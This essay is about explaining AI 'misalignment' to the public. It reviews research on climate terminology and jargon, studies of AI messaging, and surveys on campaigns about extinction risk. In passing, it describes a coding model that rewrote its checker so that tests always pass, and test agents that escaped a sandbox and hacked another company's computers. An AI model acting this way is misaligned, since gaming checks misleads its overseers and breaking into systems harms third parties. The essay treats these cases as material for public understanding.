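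"Misaligned" is hidden jargon for readers who know the word from car wheels, because they may not realize it has a technical meaning. Jargon may be harder to notice in the words researchers use to explain the term. For example, DeepMind's definition uses "knowingly" in an unusually broad sense, and readers who take it in the usual sense will imagine an AI that is aware of doing wrong. Lombrozo argues from examples and found only a few in which experts are misled too, so her essay can't show how often this happens.

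### What climate scientists learned about their vocabulary

Climate scientists have struggled with familiar words for much longer than AI researchers. Somerville and Hassol (2011), in *Communicating the science of climate change*, list terms that mean one thing to scientists and another to the public, with suggested replacements. These are six of their thirteen:

| Scientific term | What the public hears | Better choice |
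|---|---|---|
| positive feedback | good response, praise | vicious cycle, self-reinforcing cycle |
| aerosol | spray can | tiny atmospheric particle |
| manipulation | illicit tampering | scientific data processing |
| bias | distortion, political motive | offset from an observation |
| uncertainty | ignorance | range |
| values | ethics, monetary value | numbers, quantity |

"Positive feedback" can convey the opposite of what scientists mean, because it makes a process that worsens warming sound like good news. Many Americans wrongly blamed the ozone hole and spray cans for global warming, so a scientist who mentioned "aerosols" could seem to confirm that mistake. "Misaligned" might similarly reinforce the belief of someone who already expects a robot uprising.

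Hassol's longer list, *words that mean different things to scientists than they do to laypeople*, includes "model", "feedback", "value", "bias" and "risk", which all appear in explanations of AI. However, the suggested replacements don't always work for AI. A climate scientist who says "values" may mean numbers, but an alignment researcher who talks about human values means ethics, as the public would expect. Somerville and Hassol compiled their examples over several years, which is a good way to find words that people might misunderstand but doesn't measure how many listeners misunderstand them.

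In a 2021 study, Wändi Bruine de Bruin of the University of Southern California and her colleagues asked 20 Americans what eight terms meant. The terms came from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. According to the university's account of the study, Ignon's *Climate change challenge*, participants found "mitigation" the hardest. Climate scientists use it to mean slowing climate change, but more than half of the participants connected it with law or insurance, including one who thought of avoiding the cost of a lawsuit.

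Participants also misunderstood terms that seemed easy. They generally said that they understood "sustainable", but 65 per cent took the "development" in "sustainable development" to mean housing and infrastructure. They rated "abrupt change" the easiest term, then were surprised to learn that an abrupt change in the climate can take centuries. People's ratings of how easy a term is are therefore a poor guide to whether they understand it, at least when the words are familiar.

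Bruine de Bruin said in Science Friday's *Talking Through The Tangled Terms Of Climate Change* that even participants who were concerned about climate change did not necessarily understand the terms. In *Public understanding of climate change terminology in Germany*, Wege, Bruine de Bruin and Kause (2024) asked 24 people about German translations of the terms, and these participants also had difficulty.

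Small interview studies are good at discovering misunderstandings, but they can't show how common each one is. In the American study, 88 per cent of the misunderstandings came up in the first ten conversations. But percentages from small samples represent few people: 65 per cent of a group of 20 is 13 people. In the American interviews, 35 per cent confused "mitigation" with mediation or negotiation, compared with only 3 per cent in a later and better-educated sample.

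### Testing the new wording

The later sample comes from an experiment in *How the phrasing of climate change terminology impacts people's understanding* (Reinsberg, Wallot and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested simpler wording because Bruine de Bruin and her colleagues had recommended it without testing it. They showed 139 people sentences with the original IPCC terms and 146 people rewritten versions. Participants rated how easy each term was, defined it in their own words and said how sure they were. Two coders who didn't know which version a participant had read scored each definition 0, 0.5 or 1 against the IPCC's glossary.

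| Average result | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| How easy the terms seemed (1 to 7) | 4.83 | 5.17 |
| Correctness of definitions (0 to 1) | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Confidence in own definitions (1 to 7) | 4.40 | 4.84 |
| Intention to act sustainably (1 to 7) | 5.18 | 5.33 |

The new wording improved understanding, but the difference in what people intended to do could be due to chance. Explaining a term better doesn't necessarily change what people plan to do, which is one reason to judge an explanation only by how well people understand the term.

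The rewritten sentences helped with some terms more than others. People defined "carbon dioxide removal" much better when the sentence mentioned removing carbon dioxide "from the air", because they no longer had to guess what was being removed or from where. For "adaptation", the rewritten sentence added "like adjusting to climate change", which is little more than a synonym. Readers found the term easier, but their definitions were not clearly better. An explanation like this can be worse than none if it stops people from asking what the term means.

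Simpler wording can also introduce mistakes. The IPCC defines a tipping point as an irreversible change in the climate system. The new sentence used the phrase "where it is too late to stop climate change" to describe tipping points, which sounds as if nothing people did afterwards would help. Somerville and Hassol warn scientists that calling warming "inevitable" gives the same impression.

Reinsberg and colleagues mostly recruited university students, and about three quarters of the participants lived in Germany but took the survey in English. The new sentences also contained part of the answer, so some participants may simply have repeated it. Asking them to apply the term to something new would have been a harder test.

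Some researchers doubt that understanding is a realistic aim. *Genomics?*, a study of how a technology's name affects what people think of it, points out that nobody has time to learn about every new concept, so people have to act on little information. It recommends that experts study how people form quick impressions and steer people toward suitable ones. People connect "global warming" with melting ice and human causes more readily than they do "climate change", so "global warming", the less technical name, may work better even if nobody learns any climate science. This is sensible advice for choosing a name, but a name that gives people a suitable impression of AI risk wouldn't enable them to tell a model that cheats from a model that makes mistakes.

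### Plain words and definitions

In *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication*, Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019) at Ohio State University tested words that readers recognize as technical. They gave 650 American adults short paragraphs about self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue. One version of each paragraph contained ten technical terms, and the other used simpler words instead. For example, the technical version said a surgical robot worked through "AI integration through motion scaling and tremor reduction", while the plain version said programming made its movements "more precise and less shaky".

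Participants found the paragraphs easier when plain words replaced the jargon, rating their ease at an average of 5.27 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.57 for the technical version. Half of the participants could also see a definition when they moved the mouse over an underlined term. These definitions used the same words as the plain version but made no measurable difference to how easy the text seemed.

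According to Ohio State University's *The use of jargon kills people's interest in science, politics* (2020), the participants who had read the technical version also reported feeling less interested in science, less informed about it and less qualified to discuss it. Hillary Shulman, who led this part of the work, thinks difficult words make readers feel they don't belong. The journal article, *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement*, likewise concludes that jargon changes how strongly people identify with the scientific community, and that this affects their interest.

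Jargon doesn't always put readers off. Shulman and Bullock (2020), in *Don't dumb it down*, repeated the comparison with 393 Americans in the first weeks of the COVID-19 lockdowns. Twenty technical terms made a text about emergency policy seem harder by 0.74 points and a text about floods by 0.47 points, but had no clear effect on a text about the virus. Shulman and Bullock suggest that people who urgently need information will put up with difficult language. With only about 65 people per version, the difference between the virus and flood results could be due to chance. After the researchers adjusted for reading difficulty, the technical texts also seemed slightly more credible, so jargon may help a writer who wants to sound like an expert.

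*Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* (Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks, 2025) warns, citing earlier studies, that readers of a text without jargon might overestimate how much they understood and think less of the writer's expertise.

The Ohio State experiments measured how easy a text felt, and Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't directly measure comprehension. "The model was misaligned" contains no word as forbidding as "laparoscopy", so readers might rate it as very easy and still think that the model hated people. For the same reason, the failure of the pop-up definitions doesn't show that defining "misaligned" is useless. Those definitions had to overcome readers' discouragement at unknown words, whereas a definition of a familiar word like "misaligned" has to stop readers from using the wrong meaning. A pop-up seems especially unsuitable for that, because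 few people look up a word they think they know. It is safer to put the explanation in the sentence itself, as the climate researchers did.

### Explaining AI to the public

The largest study of explanations of AI is *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (May 2026), by the FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that tests ways of talking about social issues. The study tested messages about bias in AI, not about alignment. The institute gives conflicting dates for parts of the fieldwork, but all of it took place between July 2022 and August 2024, so many participants had little experience with chatbots and probably none with AI agents.

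The institute began with a pilot survey that asked 250 people to define AI in their own words. Some said that it mimics human intelligence, others that people create it or that it is a kind of computation, and others described a sentient, autonomous being. Each participant then read one of five definitions, all of which explained that AI finds patterns in data. Afterwards, 21 per cent said that their understanding of AI had changed.

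Two definitions of AI worked best. Both made people more likely to see AI as a process that finds patterns and less likely to describe it as conscious. One described AI as "a computer process that is used for identifying patterns in large amounts of data". The other also mentioned patterns but added that AI "does not have awareness or consciousness like humans do".

The FrameWorks Institute concludes that reading such a definition is enough to improve understanding. The pilot doesn't establish this, because it had no control group. Participants answered the same nine questions before and after reading it, and some may have changed their answers just because they had thought about the subject for longer. About four fifths did not report any change in their understanding.

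The institute then ran three experiments with 7,867 American adults in total. Participants read one of 32 short messages, or no message, and rated their agreement with statements about AI. About 225 people read each message. The messages the institute later recommended had small effects.

| Message | Belief | Difference from people who read nothing |
|---|---|---|
| AI is only as good as its data (two versions) | Three beliefs about bias and its harms | 3 to 7% in the intended direction |
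| People are involved at every stage (two versions) | AI doesn't need humans | 4% and 6% lower |
| AI echoes society's biases | Biased generative AI causes harm | 2% higher (not significant) |
| AI echoes the interests of the powerful | Biased generative AI causes harm | 6.5% higher |
| AI amplifies society's biases | AI is unbiased | 4% lower |

The institute tried other comparisons, such as steroids, a telescope, a rigged game, and a machine that shreds data and tapes it back together, but recommends only the echo and the amplifier, which are already common in everyday speech. Of the values it tested, it recommends justice, because people who read about the just treatment of everyone more readily agreed that biased AI harms poor and minority communities. They had just read that claim in the message, so their agreement is weak evidence of understanding. The institute also tested 32 messages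 against several beliefs, and about one in 20 of those statistical tests would look significant by chance even if no message had any effect.

Its more useful lesson for misalignment is that a definition of AI wasn't enough to teach people that AI can be biased. They also needed an explanation of how bias gets in, for example through arrest records from neighbourhoods that police had watched more closely. Someone explaining misalignment would similarly have to say how a system comes to do something its makers didn't intend.

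The institute's wording can't be reused unchanged for this purpose. The echo comparison suits a program that learns prejudice from old records, because an echo returns what somebody put in, but it doesn't explain why a program rewarded for reaching red doors might head for any red object. The phrase "identifying patterns" also doesn't prepare people for agents that break into another company's computers.

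The sentence about consciousness has a more serious side effect: in focus groups and interviews, reading that AI has no consciousness seemed to reassure people who had expected AI to take over human societies. The FrameWorks Institute welcomes this, because it wants people to discuss present harms and see AI as something humans can control. But a program can pursue the wrong target without being aware of anything, so the statement doesn't justify the reassurance. Readers may have replaced one mistaken idea with another, and the survey would have recorded this as an improvement because it listed "AI can develop a consciousness" as a misconception.

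Of the institute's examples, the one about health care comes closest to misalignment. An insurer's program uses patients' past spending to decide who should get extra care. Spending is a proxy for need, and it works badly for families who spent less because they had less money. Concrete examples help only if readers can follow each step, and the sample text could still confuse them. In it, the program labels these patients high risk and therefore excludes them from extra care, although most readers would expect high-risk patients to get more care.

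### How to test "misaligned"

The climate interviews are part of a procedure called the mental models method. Reinsberg and colleagues describe four steps: identify what people should know to make informed decisions, find out what they already know, design the text, and test it. Researchers can also survey people between the interviews and the writing to find out how common each misunderstanding is, as Ignon recommends for the climate terms.

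To explain "misaligned", researchers would first identify a decision that their audience has to make, because a head teacher buying a tutoring program needs to know different things from a voter judging a safety law. If the audience is voters, the researchers would then ask experts to draw the chain of causes behind a typical case, from the developers' choice of a proxy to the behaviour that training produces. Experts who use the word for harm to society would draw a different chain, starting with what the owner wants, so the researchers would have to decide which one to explain.

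Next they would interview about 20 people. They would start with an open question, such as what comes to mind when people hear that an AI system is misaligned, without hinting at what the term means. Later they could show a headline that contains the word and ask what probably happened, what caused it and who could fix it. Some people might think of a broken machine, others of a hostile one or a dishonest company, but nobody knows yet which of these interpretations is common.

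The survey would turn the pictures into statements that a larger sample could accept or reject, such as "A misaligned AI system must be aware of what it is doing" and "A misaligned AI system can do well on its tests." The results would show which misunderstandings are worth addressing in a short text. If hardly anyone thought that misalignment required awareness, a sentence about consciousness would be unnecessary and might give readers that idea.

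Finally, the researchers would test the text. They could ask participants about the following invented cases after the participants had read an explanation of the narrow sense.

| Case | Misaligned in the narrow sense? | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A coding model is supposed to pass some tests and rewrites them. | Yes | The reader expects hostility, or sees only a mistake. |
| A fraudster asks a chatbot with no safeguards for fake letters from a bank. | No, this is misuse. | The reader thinks that "misaligned" means harmful. |
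| A chatbot invents a court case because it has no record of the real ones. | No, this is incompetence. | The reader thinks that "misaligned" means wrong. |
| A video feed keeps a child awake by doing what its owner wants. | No | The reader is using the broad sense. |

One group would read the new explanation, another an existing definition, and a third a text of similar length about something else. The third group matters because the control group in the FrameWorks experiments read nothing, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a particular message from the effect of reading anything about AI. The groups would also have to be large enough. Reinsberg and colleagues calculated that they needed 216 people in two groups to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, a moderate effect. They would have needed about four times as many to detect a difference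 half that size. Asking the same questions again a month later would show whether people remembered anything.

### Three sample explanations

These explanations are illustrations, and nobody has tested them. The first is for a newspaper reader who has never met the term.

> Companies train AI systems by scoring the systems' output. If the score doesn't quite match what the company wants, a system may learn to score well without doing what the company wants. Researchers call this misalignment. In one case, a model was supposed to write code that passed a set of tests, but it rewrote the checking program to always report success.

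This text follows the Ohio State finding that replacing jargon with plain words works better than keeping the jargon and defining it. It introduces the technical term last, once the reader understands the idea. It also explains a mechanism, because the FrameWorks participants needed to learn how bias gets into a system, not only what AI is.

The second is for someone who thinks of *Terminator*.

An AI system can do something its makers didn't intend without being conscious or hating anyone. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. Investigators think the agents did it mainly to find out how the test was scored.

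Somerville and Hassol advise scientists to anticipate common misunderstandings to avoid reinforcing them. The FrameWorks focus groups show why the sentence about consciousness needs an example right after it. Without one, readers might conclude that there is nothing to worry about.

The third is for a parent who has read that a video app is "misaligned".

> The app does what its owner wants, which is to keep people watching. That can be bad for your child even when the software works perfectly. Some people call this misalignment, but repairing the software wouldn't help. The owner would have to give the app a different aim.

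This explanation draws on the climate interviews, in which people gave familiar words a meaning from another part of life. "Misaligned" suggests a fault that a mechanic could fix, so the explanation says there is no fault and names the person who would have to act. A parent could still wrongly conclude that misalignment never involves a fault. The video feed and the coding model in the test would reveal this kind of mistake.

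## What makes people worry or act

A message can make people worry about AI, or even sign a petition, without helping them sort the four invented cases. Most tests of messages about AI risk wouldn't show this, because researchers usually ask whether a message made people more worried, whether they think the risk should be a priority, or whether they would act on it.

People can believe that AI could kill everyone and still think other problems are more important. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined reactions to a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In an earlier survey, 59 per cent had agreed with the statement and 26 per cent had disagreed. The most common reason people gave for disagreeing was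 that other priorities, such as climate change, were more important.

More worry doesn't always mean more support for a remedy. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, frightening appeals raised people's estimates of the risk most, but hopeful ones raised support for regulation most, partly by making people think regulation could work. Persuasion can also affect opinions and actions differently. When chatbots tried to persuade 14,779 people on a range of issues, petition signing rose by 19.7 percentage points, but the researchers found no evidence that effects on attitudes went together with effects on behaviour.

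Some tests ask people how they have changed. In the pilot experiment described in *Effective AI Outreach*, people read about catastrophic risks for an average of three minutes, and 79 per cent then reported being more concerned. After reading several warnings, they could guess which answer the researcher hoped for, and this may have influenced what they reported.

### Reading about dangers

A very short message seems to have little effect on support for developing AI. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues tested single sentences and pictures. Support was 58 per cent among people who read no message, 59 per cent among those who read a sentence about AI solving the world's problems, and 55 per cent among those who read one that warned of the end of humanity.

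In May 2024 another team used whole articles in a survey of 3,165 Americans. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. One group then read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits, a second read one on its dangers, and a third read nothing more. All three groups answered on scales from 1 to 7, and the table shows how the first two differed from the third.

| Opinion | After the article on benefits | After the article on dangers |
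|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| AI's benefits outweigh its risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | no clear effect | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI | no clear effect | +0.31 |
| Science can overcome almost any problem | no clear effect | −0.22 |

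The article on dangers moved opinion further than the article on benefits. It also made people slightly less confident in science as a whole, which a campaigner for AI safety may not want. (The results for benefits and for support are identical to two decimal places, so one pair may be a copying error.)

Another reason these effects are probably a little uncertain is that the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The third group had no article to read, so impatient people could stay in that group but not in the other two.

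The article on dangers combined serious errors by AI, unfeeling robots, surveillance and pupils who no longer learn to write. The researchers acknowledge they can't say which of these changed people's minds. Most of the questions also named subjects the article had just covered. A reader could therefore become much more negative about AI without learning that a system can pursue something its makers didn't intend.

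### Do extinction warnings crowd out other worries?

Some critics think warnings about extinction do harm by drawing attention away from present problems. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a *Nature* editorial that made this complaint under the headline "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June. Each group except the control group read five news headlines with their opening lines, all about existential risks (threats to humanity's survival), immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had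 rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the style would not differ between groups.

The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| What people rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
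| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm within ten years (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm if it occurs (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one number in the last three rows is negative, whereas most should be if extinction warnings distracted people. That number, a drop of 0.42 in May, narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051), and the larger experiment in June found no such drop. Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it.

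This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make readers forget about bias or job losses. But the complaint in *Nature* is partly about the limited space in newspapers and the limited time of parliamentary committees. A person can rate both dangers highly, but extinction could still crowd bias out of news coverage and committee hearings, even if no reader became less worried about bias. In AlphaGalileo's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi draws the modest conclusion that public discussion shouldn't be "either-or".

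### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended an hour-long public event at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Soares, now the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, asking, for example, whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience had the last 13 minutes.

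*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how 89 people answered a survey before and after the event. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. Participants chose one of seven ranges, and the median answer rose from 40–60 per cent to 60–80 per cent. Kestin and Soares report this as a rise from 50 to 70 per cent, using the midpoints of the ranges.

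The average rose less than the median, by about six points, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 gave a higher one and six gave a lower one. A median can jump even when few people change their answers. If five people answer 30, 50, 50, 70 and 70, and one of those who said 50 moves up to 70, the median rises from 50 to 70, but the average rises only from 54 to 58.

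People who said they had known little about the subject changed most.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Gave a higher answer | Gave a lower answer | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The survey asked about familiarity only after the event, so the pattern has two plausible explanations. Newcomers may have learned more from a first lecture, or people surprised by the talk may have decided afterward that they hadn't known much before it. The fall among experts comes from two people.

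The audience was also unusual. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and 93 per cent agreed with the CAIS sentence when they arrived, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll. Their median estimate of the risk before the talk was ten times the 5 per cent that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey, although those researchers weren't asked to assume that companies would carry on unimpeded. The same talk might bore or annoy a different audience.

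Without a control group, it is hard to say what caused the change. Only about an hour passed between the surveys, so outside news probably wasn't the cause. Soares's arguments may have persuaded people, but sitting among others who took the danger seriously may also have influenced them, or they may have wanted to give the speaker the answer he had argued for. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left because they were unconvinced, the results overstate the change. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection and the social pressure. They could have solved part of the problem by asking a random half of the audience to answer the second survey just before the talk.

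Participants' average confidence in their estimates also rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares think this suggests a sense of greater clarity. But people can feel clear about something and be wrong, as were the Americans who found "abrupt change" easy to understand. The survey had no question about why AI might be dangerous. A newcomer whose estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent may have learned how training can produce an unintended goal, or may have come to picture a film villain like Skynet more vividly.

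### Jobs, children and extinction compared

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to compare 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each screen showed four randomly chosen messages, and respondents picked the most and least compelling. Each respondent did this 15 times, seeing each message about three times on average.

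Jobs scored highest and children second. The three messages about children also had the most consistent scores. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and existential risk came last overall. The abstract says it came last "across all demographics", but the main text reports that it came second to last in some groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The method, called maximum difference scaling, makes people choose between messages. This helps because people who rate messages one at a time often call everything important, as many did when choosing worries from a list. But the scores show only how the messages compare with each other. Suppose that 30 in 100 people would sign a petition after reading about jobs and 28 in 100 after reading about extinction. Extinction could still come last on nearly every screen if most people found jobs slightly more compelling. The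 study also had no group that read nothing, so it's possible that none of the 18 messages would make anyone sign anything.

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to find which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact their representative. They measured which messages people found compelling but didn't observe whether anyone took these actions, so their results don't show which messages mobilise people. In their focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. The highest-scoring theme may therefore be one that people worry about privately.

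Three messages are also a small sample of what one could say on a theme. Mental health did badly mainly because of one message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average would have been zero, meaning that people chose the other two as best about as often as they chose them as worst. Different extinction messages might also have done better or worse.

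A British experiment came closer to measuring action. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal on Manifund, the Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, described a "mobilization gap" between the many people who worry about AI and the few who do anything. It planned to assign people at random to read about different harms, then record what they intended to do and whether they signed a petition. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post by a technology entrepreneur, reports the results of the lab's trial with 3,467 British adults. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. Over a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

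The top theme scores exactly 100, so the index is presumably relative, and a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14 per cent of readers would act. The trial agrees with Trippenbach and colleagues about extinction but not about jobs, which came well behind the environment in Britain. Trippenbach and colleagues didn't include an environmental theme, so they couldn't compare it with their top theme.

### The case for starting with familiar harms

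Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why extinction might be a poor subject for a campaign. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling, and they engage more readily with what they can relate to their own lives. They acknowledge that nobody has directly tested whether these explanations apply to AI.

Their political argument, that a law passed because of one harm can help with others, is better. After reports of young people who killed themselves following long conversations with chatbots, lawmakers might require safety tests before release, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and liability for damage. All of these would also help against a model with an unintended goal. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives a British precedent. After the schoolgirl Molly Russell died,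 her father spoke publicly about the harmful content that Instagram had recommended to her, and the Online Safety Act that followed covers far more than that kind of content.

One success doesn't show how often this works. The same post mentions gun control in the United States, where enormous public pressure after school shootings didn't produce the federal law that campaigners wanted. Trippenbach and colleagues also warn that lawmakers could stop at parental controls or an age limit for chatbots, which would calm the public and do nothing about more capable systems.

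Messages about job loss are especially likely to lead people to demand something other than work on misalignment in the narrow sense. An insurance clerk who loses her job to software learns nothing about that problem from the experience. She has good reason to ask for compensation or retraining, but little reason to ask for tests that detect a model hiding its aims.

Messages about children can explain misalignment, but the writer has to know how the harm came about. Suppose a company rewards a chatbot for answers that users like, and the chatbot learns to agree with a lonely boy when he says that his friends all hate him. The company didn't want this. A leaflet could describe the case in four sentences, and readers would understand the idea of a proxy without seeing the word. If the company had deliberately designed the chatbot to keep the boy talking, the same leaflet would give a false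 account of what went wrong.

### The case for naming takeover

Some campaigners say directly what they fear. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a gathering in Berkeley, California, where people who normally make videos about romance novels, climate change or tech tips got advice on warning people that rogue AI could wipe out humankind. ControlAI, which campaigns in Britain and elsewhere, asks visitors to its website to sign a statement calling for binding rules against dangerous models. According to its *Sign our open statement*, more than 200,000 people have joined and more than 100 British lawmakers have supported it.

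These figures, which are ControlAI's own, show that warnings of extinction can get signatures, but not how many people saw the statement and ignored it. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* compares the 300 or so people who came to the largest protest by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction, with the 1,800 who signed a petition against a data centre in a small American town. But travelling to a protest takes a whole day and signing a petition takes a minute, and a comparison of petitions would give the opposite result.

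A direct message also needs to persuade fewer people if it reaches the right ones. A hundred lawmakers can introduce a bill, whatever the average voter thinks of their reasons. Anyone who signs ControlAI's statement is also unlikely to be satisfied with an age limit, so their demand fits the danger. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction didn't reliably reduce concern about other harms, which removes one objection to this approach.

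It is less clear whether the public has tired of such warnings. Trippenbach and colleagues write that concern about losing control of AI has held steady at around 60 per cent in various polls. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports a fall from 67 to 36 per cent in two years and credits the figures to the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different questions. Both predate the autumn 2026 polls, in which large majorities were concerned about human survival or wanted AI kept under human control.

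In its statement, ControlAI tells readers that Nobel laureates, leading scientists and the heads of AI companies have warned of extinction. This may be a good reason to take the danger seriously, but the statement doesn't explain how a machine could come to threaten anyone or take over, so someone could sign it and still fail all four invented cases.

Campaigners may be able to combine the two approaches. In July and August 2026 the research company Engagious ran focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women used a dial to record their reactions as they listened to messages about AI. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a three-part story that appealed to all four groups. The story starts with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moves to the OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox and hacked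 others, and ends with future catastrophes.

A campaigner could explain misalignment in the middle part of the story. Engagious's summary covers escape, hacking and deception, and the campaigner could add a sentence about the agents' apparent interest in how their test was scored. Nobody knows whether that sentence would make the story less gripping. Dials record how people feel from moment to moment but don't measure what they have understood.

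An experiment could measure both whether a text leads people to act and whether it helps them tell the four cases apart. Researchers would give people a text about jobs, children, extinction, the break-in or something unrelated, then offer them a real petition to sign and ask them to sort the cases. For example, 20 in 100 people might sign after reading about jobs and 40 might sort the cases correctly, compared with 15 and 70 after reading about the break-in. Campaigners could then decide whether the better understanding was worth five fewer signatures per 100 people.

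### When an effective message misleads

Campaigners who choose messages only by their effect have no particular reason to prefer accurate ones, and even a true story can give readers a false idea of how likely a harm is. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend stories about present harms partly because people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example. They acknowledge that a widely reported suicide can therefore make such deaths seem more common than they are, but still regard vivid stories of this kind as useful for raising the issue, "regardless of how common they may be".

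Warnings of extinction have the same weakness. A reader who hears only the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't learn that researchers disagree. Half of the AI researchers who answered the 2023 question put the probability at 5 per cent or less. They may be wrong, and 5 per cent is still a high risk. One of the specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that vivid stories make superintelligence very easy to talk about, which doesn't mean that it poses the greatest risk.

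A message can also mislead people about what they are supporting. For example, a campaigner who mainly fears an AI takeover might read that messages about children score higher than messages about extinction. She might then collect parents' signatures for independent audits of chatbots and present the signatures to a minister as support for strict limits on the most powerful models. The parents could reasonably feel used.

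In the campaigner's defence, people often support the same law for different reasons. A cyclist and an asthmatic can both want fewer cars in the town centre without having to explain their motives to each other. Trippenbach and colleagues have also published their strategy. The problem arises when the parents and the campaigner want different laws and only she knows it. She could add one line to her leaflet: "We also want these audits because we think future AI systems could escape human control." Some parents would then decline to sign, and she would have fewer signatures to show the minister, but he could trust that the people who signed had been told why she wanted the audits.
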